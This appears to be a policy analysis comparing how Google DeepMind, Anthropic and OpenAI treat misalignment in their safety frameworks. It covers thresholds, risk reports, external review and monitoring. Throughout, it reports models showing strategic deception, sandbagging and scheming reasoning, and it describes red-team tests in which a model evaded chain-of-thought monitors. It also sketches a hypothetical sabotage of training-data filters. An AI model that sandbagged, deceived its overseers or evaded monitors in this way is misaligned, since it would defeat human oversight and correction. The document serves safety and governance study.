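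Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro in many cases. It did noticeably better on two situational awareness tests but much worse on one stealth test, "Oversight Pattern". The drop is probably not deliberate, since a new model can easily get worse at one narrow task. But sandbagging would also lower the score, and the score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Outside testers, whom Google does not name, found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might encounter such deception in rare real situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

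Google relied on the argument from inability when it released this model. It had evidence that the model would sometimes deceive people, but set that evidence aside because the model was not skilled enough to do much damage. That is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the release depend on fifteen tests that outside reviewers consider weak evidence about deployment.

Under machine learning research, Google also reports some independent support from outside testers, who tested whether the model could sabotage AI research. It was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. The testers thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way on its own.

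Other tests suggest that the models' tendencies were not improving. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. Much of the sabotage in these tests came from role-play, in which the model recognised the scenario as fictional and acted the part of a misaligned AI. This makes the results less alarming, because role-play may not carry over into real work. The other main cause was that the models pursued a goal so hard that they overstepped unstated limits. This tendency probably does carry over, and it seemed to get stronger as the models became more capable.

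### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google said it could no longer rule out that the unmitigated Gemini 4 Argon was "approaching" the stealth TCL, according to a statement quoted by thezvi. This wording is doubly cautious, because the TCL is itself defined by what Google cannot rule out. Google did not declare that Argon had reached the threshold.

| Model | Results published | Threshold | Result |
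|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | Neither reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | Neither reached; 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 situational awareness tests solved |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Google could not rule out that the unmitigated model was approaching it |

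The table leaves out the models released between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for each of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and four numbered Flash models from May to September. But in July 2026, its *Frontier safety* page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had been out for five months.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) goes well beyond test results. Its "Loss of Control" chapter covers the TCL, the automation of Google's own research, the overall risk of losing control and the model's alignment. Google describes the last three as new assessments. The chapter examines both what Argon can do and whether it cheats, exploits loopholes in its instructions or oversteps them.

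Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Some parts of that research are becoming automated, but people remain involved. If that is right, Argon falls short of the acceleration threshold, and Google does not have to produce a safety case about misalignment.

Thezvi welcomes the report's length but complains that many of its scores are hard to interpret. The blogger also doubts the move towards "holistic" assessments, where a company runs many tests and then forms an overall view. This approach works if the company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, but fails if its leaders treat the process as a formality. The worry applies especially to the stealth threshold, because Google gives no fixed score at which a model reaches it.

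According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*, Google extended access to Argon from selected testers to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Google's safeguards include monitors that read the model's chain of thought and watch its actions, and a dedicated team responds to alerts. Google avoids training the model directly against these monitors, since that could teach it to hide its reasoning.

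Once Google can no longer be confident that a model is incapable of undermining control, it has to rely more on evidence about how the model tends to behave. A model that recognises tests can distort this evidence too. The blogger thezvi reports that Argon is much more aware of being tested, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. In reasoning that thezvi quotes, Argon considers tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, but decides against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The same reasoning would give Argon no reason to hold back if it thought nobody was watching.

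## How did misalignment become a threshold of its own at Anthropic?

Google first gave misalignment its own section and later merged it with automated AI research, while Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with misalignment only through thresholds for a model's abilities, first its ability to copy itself and then its ability to do AI research. Version 3.0 gave misalignment its own threshold and dropped Anthropic's promise to pause if it could not make its models safe.

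### Autonomous replication as an early trigger

Anthropic modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a level of capability with a set of safeguards. Unlike biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, the policy set rules for systems nobody had built, which Anthropic compared to "building the airplane while flying it". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

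One trigger for stronger safeguards was autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means that a model can keep copies of itself running and get around obstacles without human help. Google's first framework had a similar threshold called autonomy.

In October 2024, version 2.0 turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but would not be required to apply them. Anthropic explained in its change log that it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require the next set of safeguards, ASL-3.

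The checkpoint was also easier to reach than its purpose suggests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the definition, which is the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic saw this as a step towards systems that earn their own money and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations". Doing a day's programming is far short of that, so it made sense to treat the checkpoint as a reason to investigate further.

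### The affirmative case

Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D). A model would reach this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems scale up. Anthropic would then need at least ASL-3 security. It also expected to need "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals.

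In March 2025, version 2.1 split this threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered the automation of entry-level research, and the higher one covered dramatic acceleration. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative" case that identified the most immediate misalignment risks and explained how Anthropic had mitigated them. It had to give positive reasons to think the risk was under control, and could not simply report that its tests had found nothing wrong. This is close to what Google calls a safety case.

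Anthropic therefore attached misalignment to a level of research ability. Version 2.2, from May 2025, explains why in a note about theft. Anthropic was excluding sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that this did little harm at AI R&D-4, because the danger at that level generally came from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than from stolen weights.

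Like Google's research thresholds, this one missed models that were dangerous but not good at research. A model that only reviewed code or prepared training data could do serious damage without coming close to *fully* automating anyone's job.

### Why Anthropic began reporting early

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

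This problem follows from the definition. Weak models fail research tasks, so they clearly don't meet it. As models improve, they pass most of the tasks that anyone can score, and the company has to judge whether passing them amounts to doing the job. If it decides that the answer is yes, that same company has to do a lot of extra work.

Anthropic decided to write the reports without first settling whether a model had crossed the threshold. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had published a pilot report on the misalignment risk from the company's deployed models, to prepare for possible future obligations under the policy. Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, so Anthropic (2025) described the pilot report as "not currently load-bearing", meaning that no decision under the policy depended on it. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report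 for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it kept that promise with the report on Opus 4.6.

This was a good way to handle an unreliable threshold, because it is better to spend some staff time on an unnecessary report than to risk leaving a dangerous model unexamined.

However, the binding duty never seems to have taken effect. Anthropic had not declared that any model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold when Version 3.0 replaced it, only 14 days after the announcement about Opus 4.6.

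### A row of its own

In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its future safety levels with a table with one row for each threshold. The first column described the threshold, the second summarised what Anthropic planned to do, and the third listed what Anthropic recommended that every frontier developer do. Two rows covered chemical and biological weapons, one covered automated research, and one covered what Anthropic then called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities".

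Anthropic had renamed this row "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, most likely in version 3.3, of 26 May. The row still had its old name in version 3.1, of April. The change log lists "minor terminology changes" for version 3.3, and none of its entries for versions 3.2 or 3.4 would cover a new title. Anthropic's reports changed in the same way. The first threat model in the February *Risk Report* (2026) is titled "Sabotage", and the corresponding chapter in the August report is titled "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

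The threshold's title differs between versions 3.0 and 3.4, but its definition is word for word the same. The four conditions of reliance, access, autonomy and subterfuge must together make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Sabotage can therefore count without being catastrophic itself. Suppose a model maintains the software that filters training data at an AI company, and engineers accept most of its changes after a quick look. The model alters the filter so that its successor learns to hide its reasoning from monitors. Nothing breaks, nobody notices, and the company trusts the successor with even more work. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, since people can usually undo what they catch in time.

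The old title described this threshold better. The systems have to be capable of such sabotage "if directed toward this goal", so even a perfectly well-behaved model can meet the threshold. The definition covers the opportunity for sabotage, leaving the argument that follows to address whether the model is inclined to take it.

Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so the same model could fall below the threshold when it answers customers' questions about cooking and above it when it runs experiments on Anthropic's servers. Google's stealth threshold, by contrast, depends only on what the model can do. Anthropic's approach fits Barrett and colleagues' point about Google's tests, that a model with broad access needs less stealth to cause severe harm. It also gives the company an obvious remedy, reducing the model's access.

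The disadvantage is that the wording is vague. Anthropic does not define "highly", "extensive" or "moderate" with a test or number, and it admits that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Google's stealth threshold is vague in the same way.

### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

In this row, Anthropic promises to describe the risk in its Risk Reports. It only recommends the strong argument against sabotage, and does not guarantee that it will meet that recommendation itself, because future models may be increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing".

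The recommended argument can be simple at first. While the risk is only just plausible, Anthropic thinks a developer may rely heavily on what its models cannot do, much as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably have to combine several kinds of support. It could limit what models can reach and have their code reviewed, monitor their behaviour, show that they cannot sabotage anything irreversibly, and offer evidence that they do not tend to deceive or manipulate.

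The commitments Anthropic makes for itself are mostly about Risk Reports. It has to publish one every three to six months, whether or not any model has crossed a threshold. For each threat, the report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the relevant threshold. Where relevant, the report must also discuss whether Anthropic meets the standard it recommends to the industry. Anthropic must also explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

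The reports also cover some models that the public cannot use. They include an internal model if Anthropic determines that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. They also include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed.

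That rule only partly solves the problem that a test just before release may come too late. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination about a model that is already in internal use, so the model could be working on its successor before anyone outside the company reads about the risk. Google's rule on high-risk internal use is stricter in that somebody must accept the risk first, but it does not require Google to tell the public by any such deadline.

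Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do in response. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. Since version 3.4 of the policy, at least 200 employees must receive a completely unredacted copy, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic says some of the information has become too sensitive to share so widely.

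### Misalignment also appears under automated research

Misalignment appears a second time in the table, in the row on automated R&D. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose systems reach this threshold make three arguments. The first is that outsiders, including those backed by the most capable states, cannot use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, cannot do so either. The third is that nobody has given the models dangerous goals in training, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

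For this last argument, Anthropic recommends much the same measures as in the misalignment row, "but to a greater degree". It also sets a higher standard of evidence. By this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research that goes into risk assessments, and they may be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. The developer should therefore examine whether the systems have manipulated its evidence.

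This task is much harder than the one in the misalignment row. Suppose a model writes the tests for its successor, runs them and summarises the results for a human reviewer. A summary that reports no problems might mean that the successor is safe, or that the model protected it. To tell which, the company would need some evidence produced without the model's involvement.

Anthropic's own, more specific plans in this row include "eyes on everything", a central log of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also wants to test its auditing methods and to study models' internal workings as part of its alignment assessments.

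Which of the two rows applies depends on the definition of the automated R&D threshold, and Anthropic has changed it twice since February.

| Version | When the threshold is met |
|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or AI capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, plausibly in large part because of automation |
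| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration |

Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding condition, and doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet it. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

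Version 3.4 made the condition stricter. Suppose that AI capabilities once advanced by 10 units a year without help from AI and would now advance by only 5 because the easy gains are gone, but AI tools keep the pace at 10. That is twice the current pace without AI, so it would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress would also have to reach 20, double the original pace. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect an acceleration, and that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement.

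That reasoning works for self-improvement but not for misalignment. In the example, AI systems account for half of all progress, so they must be deeply involved in the research and well placed to sabotage it. Yet the company would stay below the threshold, so the stricter standard of evidence would not apply. The misalignment row would have to cover the risk of sabotage instead.

### What only the research threshold triggers

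External review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that outside readers could not properly judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated R&D threshold. Meeting every condition in the misalignment row therefore does not by itself make external review a requirement.

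When a review is due, Anthropic must choose a reviewer with no financial interest in the company and give it an almost unredacted report. It asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can criticise Anthropic's reasoning and its redactions, and the company may not stop them from publishing their concerns, except to withhold confidential information. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has approved the choice of reviewers and can request a review of any report. This gives misalignment a second route to external review if the trustees choose to use it.

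Anthropic has also asked for reviews voluntarily. METR, the testing organisation, reviewed the pilot sabotage report in 2025 and the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Someone who read only the section might well have missed this, which is a good argument for making such reviews compulsory for misalignment too.

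Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on the research threshold in the same way. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them.

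### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In August 2026, Anthropic still judged that it had not met the automated R&D threshold. According to Webull, a trading platform that carries company news, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements in the models. It had faced essentially the same difficulty with AI R&D-4.

Anthropic changed its answer in November, in documents for its stock market listing. In the first amended filing, it warned that it might soon meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a second amendment, on 10 November, that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not consider that model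 to have met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The policy allows for this because the threshold covers acceleration Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

The rule on external review is narrower because it applies only to a report that covers a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model is one. Read literally, the policy could leave the company above the threshold with no duty to let outsiders review its next Risk Report. That would be an odd result, and Anthropic may well interpret the rule more broadly. The commitment to delay also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it applies only if there is clear evidence that competitors are not close behind.

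Anthropic may soon change these rules again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update to keep humans in control of frontier development. At the time, Anthropic did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

### Did version 3 weaken the policy?

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One is that version 3 of the policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. His description of the text is largely correct. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised adequate safeguards regardless of what other companies did, while version 3.4 requires delay only in the two situations described above.

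Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not arisen by February 2026, but says it seemed likely enough to prepare for. It also says that specifying controls for future models in advance had proved too rigid.

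The argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. Google similarly counts other companies' models in its own favour only when it weighs misuse. Misaligned models at different companies are separate dangers. Suppose two companies each run an independent 2% risk of a catastrophe caused by their own models. The combined risk is just under 4%, and a pause by either company would cut it roughly in half. Anthropic could reply that its safety research lowers the other company's 2%, or that a pause would only let a riskier company take its place. But those are claims about Anthropic's influence, and every competing company could make them about itself.

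Version 3 contains a check on this kind of reasoning. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make its own contribution to the risk relatively small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also admit when it thinks the absolute risk is significant.

For misalignment, the old policy was also less protective than the criticism suggests. It required an affirmative case only after a model had crossed a threshold that Anthropic found hard to assess and never declared crossed. The new policy requires an account of the risk several times a year but does not oblige Anthropic to stop if the account is alarming. The public gets more information sooner, but Anthropic has given up a commitment that might have mattered a great deal in the worst case.

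Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it can still pause voluntarily, and it has since postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet first, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

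Six weeks is a substantial delay when, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down even when its policy doesn't require it. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it wants, and Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. He called for a law that would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model if they judged its risks unacceptable.

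## Where does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put misalignment?

OpenAI has never set a threshold for misalignment itself. Under its first framework, from 2023, it tracked several abilities that a misaligned model would need. Its current framework lists most of them as research topics. OpenAI still has duties related to misalignment, but they begin mainly when a model becomes good at hacking.

### The beta framework and its levels of autonomy

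The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023), published that December, rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories: cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

OpenAI justified the autonomy category partly by misuse, as Google DeepMind did five months later. An autonomous model would let people run large operations that adapt when someone tries to stop them. OpenAI also argued that, even without malicious users, a model that could copy itself and survive outside the company would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

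| Level in the beta | What the model can do | Nearest equivalent in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to | None |
| Medium | Chain actions together and acquire resources, such as a rented server; or write well-specified code in a simple test project | None; long-range autonomy covers much longer chains of action |
| High | Do open-ended, original machine learning work in a production codebase | AI self-improvement, High (Tracked Category) |
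| Critical | Survive and copy itself with minimal instruction | Autonomous replication and adaptation (Research Category) |
| Critical | Get its own weights out past current security | None by name; the hacking ability falls under cybersecurity |
| Critical | Do AI research with no human help | AI self-improvement, Critical (Tracked Category) |

OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was high or lower. If a model could survive and copy itself, OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards brought the score down to high or lower.

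However, the second score was a poor check on misalignment. OpenAI planned to get it by rerunning the tests with the model's safeguards in place. If safety training stopped a model from copying itself during the test, its score would fall, even if it could still copy itself elsewhere. A misaligned model that underperformed on the tests in order to be released would also score lower. OpenAI dropped this method in version 2 and called it "flawed".

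The beta framework contained only one sentence about alignment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices. OpenAI wrote that it would need dependable evidence that a critical-level model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. Taken literally, this is a high standard, and a model that met it would be close to safe. But OpenAI did not explain how it would determine whether a model met the standard, or how sure it would have to be.

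### What happened to autonomy in version 2

In April 2025, OpenAI split the autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, which have no thresholds. OpenAI explained that self-improvement posed a distinct risk, that AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track, and that its threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough for them to be Tracked Categories.

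OpenAI had placed its tests for deception under persuasion, but later moved persuasion out of the framework. Deception now appears as an example under Undermining Safeguards, a new Research Category. Sandbagging is another new Research Category.

The change mattered most for replication. In the beta, the ability to self-replicate was enough to make a model critical. In version 2, OpenAI's "potential response" is to make replication a Tracked Category, so a model that can copy itself triggers nothing until OpenAI revises the framework. The definition is also narrower, because the model must be able to cause severe harm without using any ability that OpenAI already tracks. A model that escapes by hacking therefore falls under the cyber category.

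OpenAI also relaxed its restrictions on models that can do research. Under the beta, it could not release a model that remained High in autonomy after safeguards. Version 2 lists only security controls as safeguards for a model that reaches High in self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

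### Why undermining safeguards is not a Tracked Category

OpenAI defines undermining safeguards as a model's ability and propensity to act against the safeguards placed on it. A model could deceive its overseers, collude with the AI systems that monitor it, or plant weaknesses in the code that is supposed to contain it. These are central examples of misalignment, so it is worth checking them against OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk:

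- **Plausible.** OpenAI must be able to identify a path from the ability to severe harm. It describes one itself under cybersecurity, where it warns that a model able to get past sandboxing (isolation from other systems) or monitoring could leave the company unable to manage any other risk.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI must have tests that closely track the potential for harm. This criterion is the hardest to meet, because a model that is good at deception may also deceive the test.
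- **Severe.** The harm must meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Switching off a monitor hurts nobody directly, so the severity depends on what the model does next.
- **Net new.** The harm must be out of reach with the tools of about 2021. Undermining safeguards clearly qualifies, since no software then could deceive its overseers in this way.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it. They can usually reverse sabotage that they catch early, but a hidden flaw in a safeguard might do its damage before anyone finds it.

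OpenAI does not say which criterion the ability to undermine safeguards fails to meet. It gives two general reasons for putting an ability in a Research Category. Some abilities need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken safeguards against risks OpenAI already tracks.

The second reason describes undermining safeguards almost exactly, so OpenAI seems to see it as something that makes other dangers worse. Measurement is probably a problem as well, since *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes Tracked Categories as areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards.

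### How a hacking threshold triggers misalignment safeguards

AI Lab Watch reads version 2 as requiring safeguards against misalignment only in the cyber category. OpenAI's table of thresholds supports this for models at High:

- In biology and chemistry, a High model needs security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release.
- In cybersecurity, it needs both of those, and also safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.
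- In self-improvement, it needs only security controls.

For all three categories, the table requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says that its approach to Critical models will need to be robust to misalignment as well as to malicious people. AI Lab Watch's reading is therefore right about the firm requirements at High, but too narrow for the framework as a whole.

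AI Lab Watch also points out that OpenAI justifies the cyber requirement at High by describing a model that can hack *and* has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long attack without human direction. It's unclear whether a model needs both abilities before the requirement applies. If it does, OpenAI could deploy a skilled hacking model widely among its staff without misalignment safeguards, on the grounds that the model could not work alone for long enough. That judgement would depend on tests for long-range autonomy, but this is a Research Category, and OpenAI has not committed to running those tests on every model.

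It makes sense to start with hacking because companies contain models with sandboxes, permissions and monitors, which are all software that a skilled hacker can break. A model without that skill is easier to contain, whether or not it is misaligned.

A model that does AI research may not need to hack anything to sabotage its successor. If engineers let it write the successor's training code, it already has the access it needs. Google and Anthropic both set their strictest expectations about misalignment for models that can do AI research, while OpenAI's framework lists no misalignment safeguards at the High level of its self-improvement category. AI Lab Watch wanted internal deployment at that level to trigger those safeguards too. Google's framework instead has a gap for models that are skilled at hacking.

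OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Unlike Google, it does not limit this exception to misuse. But it must show that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. That should be difficult for misalignment, because a competitor's release does not make OpenAI's own model any safer.

### What OpenAI would accept as evidence

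In an appendix, OpenAI lists five claims it could make about a misaligned model, with possible safeguards and evidence for each.

| Claim | Possible safeguards | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot act alone | None, since this is a finding about ability | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Its values are sound | Training that carries over to new situations; techniques that steer the model away from deception | Red teams fail to provoke harmful behaviour; records of past models show no significant surprises |
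| It follows instructions | Detailed rules that exclude dangerous actions; training to avoid needless risk | Large-scale use in realistic settings, without lies to users or attempts to escape |
| Overseers would catch it | AI monitors, human approval, and logs that nobody can edit | Red teams train a hostile agent, and the monitors detect most of its harmful actions |
| The system would stop it | Limits on internet access, credentials and files | Attempts to break the protections; tests of whether the model can defeat simpler versions of them |

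OpenAI needs at least one adequate claim for every plausible known way the model could cause severe harm. It presents the table as illustrative and sets no thresholds for passing. AI Lab Watch objects that the general standard, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, could fit any level of danger, so readers learn very little from it.

The blog's main concern is the claims on values and instructions, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model is not scheming. If a model sabotages one task in 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing the sabotage. If OpenAI's staff then gave the model a million tasks, they should expect about ten acts of sabotage. A model that recognised the test would be even harder to catch.

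The claim about oversight can rest on better evidence, because red teams can train an agent to be as hostile as they like and test whether the monitors catch it. The result does not depend on the real model being well-intentioned. This is close to the standard that version 2.0 of Google's framework sets for safety cases. But OpenAI has not committed to this kind of evidence, and could rely on the weaker claims if it judged them sufficient.

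AI Lab Watch adds that the Research Category on undermining safeguards does not seem to affect this part of the framework. The two are loosely linked, though. If a High or Critical model is found to be able or inclined to undermine safeguards, OpenAI says it might require its case for those safeguards to hold despite this. That would be a strong rule if it were binding, but OpenAI lists it only as a "potential response".

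### The first models at High

OpenAI releases its models with reports called system cards. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* has a section on sandbagging, labelled as an update on a Research Category, with tests by Apollo Research. OpenAI has therefore published at least some results for abilities it does not track.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, covers the first model that OpenAI launched as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI also treated this coding model as High in biology, as it had other recent models, but not in self-improvement. Of these ratings, only the one for cybersecurity could trigger the requirement for safeguards against misalignment.

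OpenAI then applied the cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card covers whether the model might act against the company in a section titled "Misalignment risks and internal deployment". That section comes last in the chapter's list of safeguards, after trusted access and security controls, so readers may not think to look for it among defences against hackers.

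### GPT-6 Astra, the first model at Critical

By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring every agentic use of the model for risky actions and misalignment, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read Astra's chain of thought and can trigger a security response that interrupts it.

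OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded monitoring system. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

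In version 2, the High cyber row requires misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI went further when it released Astra in September. Its *Safety Overview* of the model says that the company strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or misalignment. OpenAI also monitored for misalignment whenever outside customers used Astra with tools.

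OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors.

These tests show what Astra can do when asked, but they don't show that it does so on its own. OpenAI wrote in the system card that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer, an AI news outlet, also quotes OpenAI's concern that a misaligned model might lead the company to false conclusions in tests of whether the model can be monitored. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. This is one researcher's suspicion, though his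 job makes him well placed to form it.

OpenAI responds that the model's alignment is the main protection and that monitoring its reasoning is an extra layer. In the appendix's terms, this relies less on the claim that overseers would catch a misaligned model and more on the claim that the model's values are sound. OpenAI describes Astra as the most aligned model in the world, but evidence of good values comes largely from observing a model's behavior, and Astra has become better at controlling what its overseers see.

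The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls the model's combination of less frequent but better hidden misbehavior "scary". It also expresses doubt about OpenAI's claim that recurrent depth, a new technique used in the model, had little or nothing to do with the decline in monitorability. If the technique is partly responsible, OpenAI's design choices may be weakening one of its main safeguards.

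Sandbagging also affects whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold. It could not have hidden Astra's cyber rating, which was already at the highest level, but the possibility of it would make a low score in biology or self-improvement less reassuring. OpenAI could respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Only the second option is much use when the company cannot tell whether a model is sandbagging.

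Apollo Research should provide some outside evidence. According to thezvi, six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one of them on whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because it dislikes a finding.

### Has OpenAI replaced version 2?

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It seems not to have done so. It announced the revision on 18 August, after failing to rule out Critical for Astra, and confirmed the rating two weeks later, apparently without a new version in place. Some work on Astra that met OpenAI's new controls also continued. This satisfied the rule on Critical models only if those controls count as the safeguards OpenAI was supposed to specify first.

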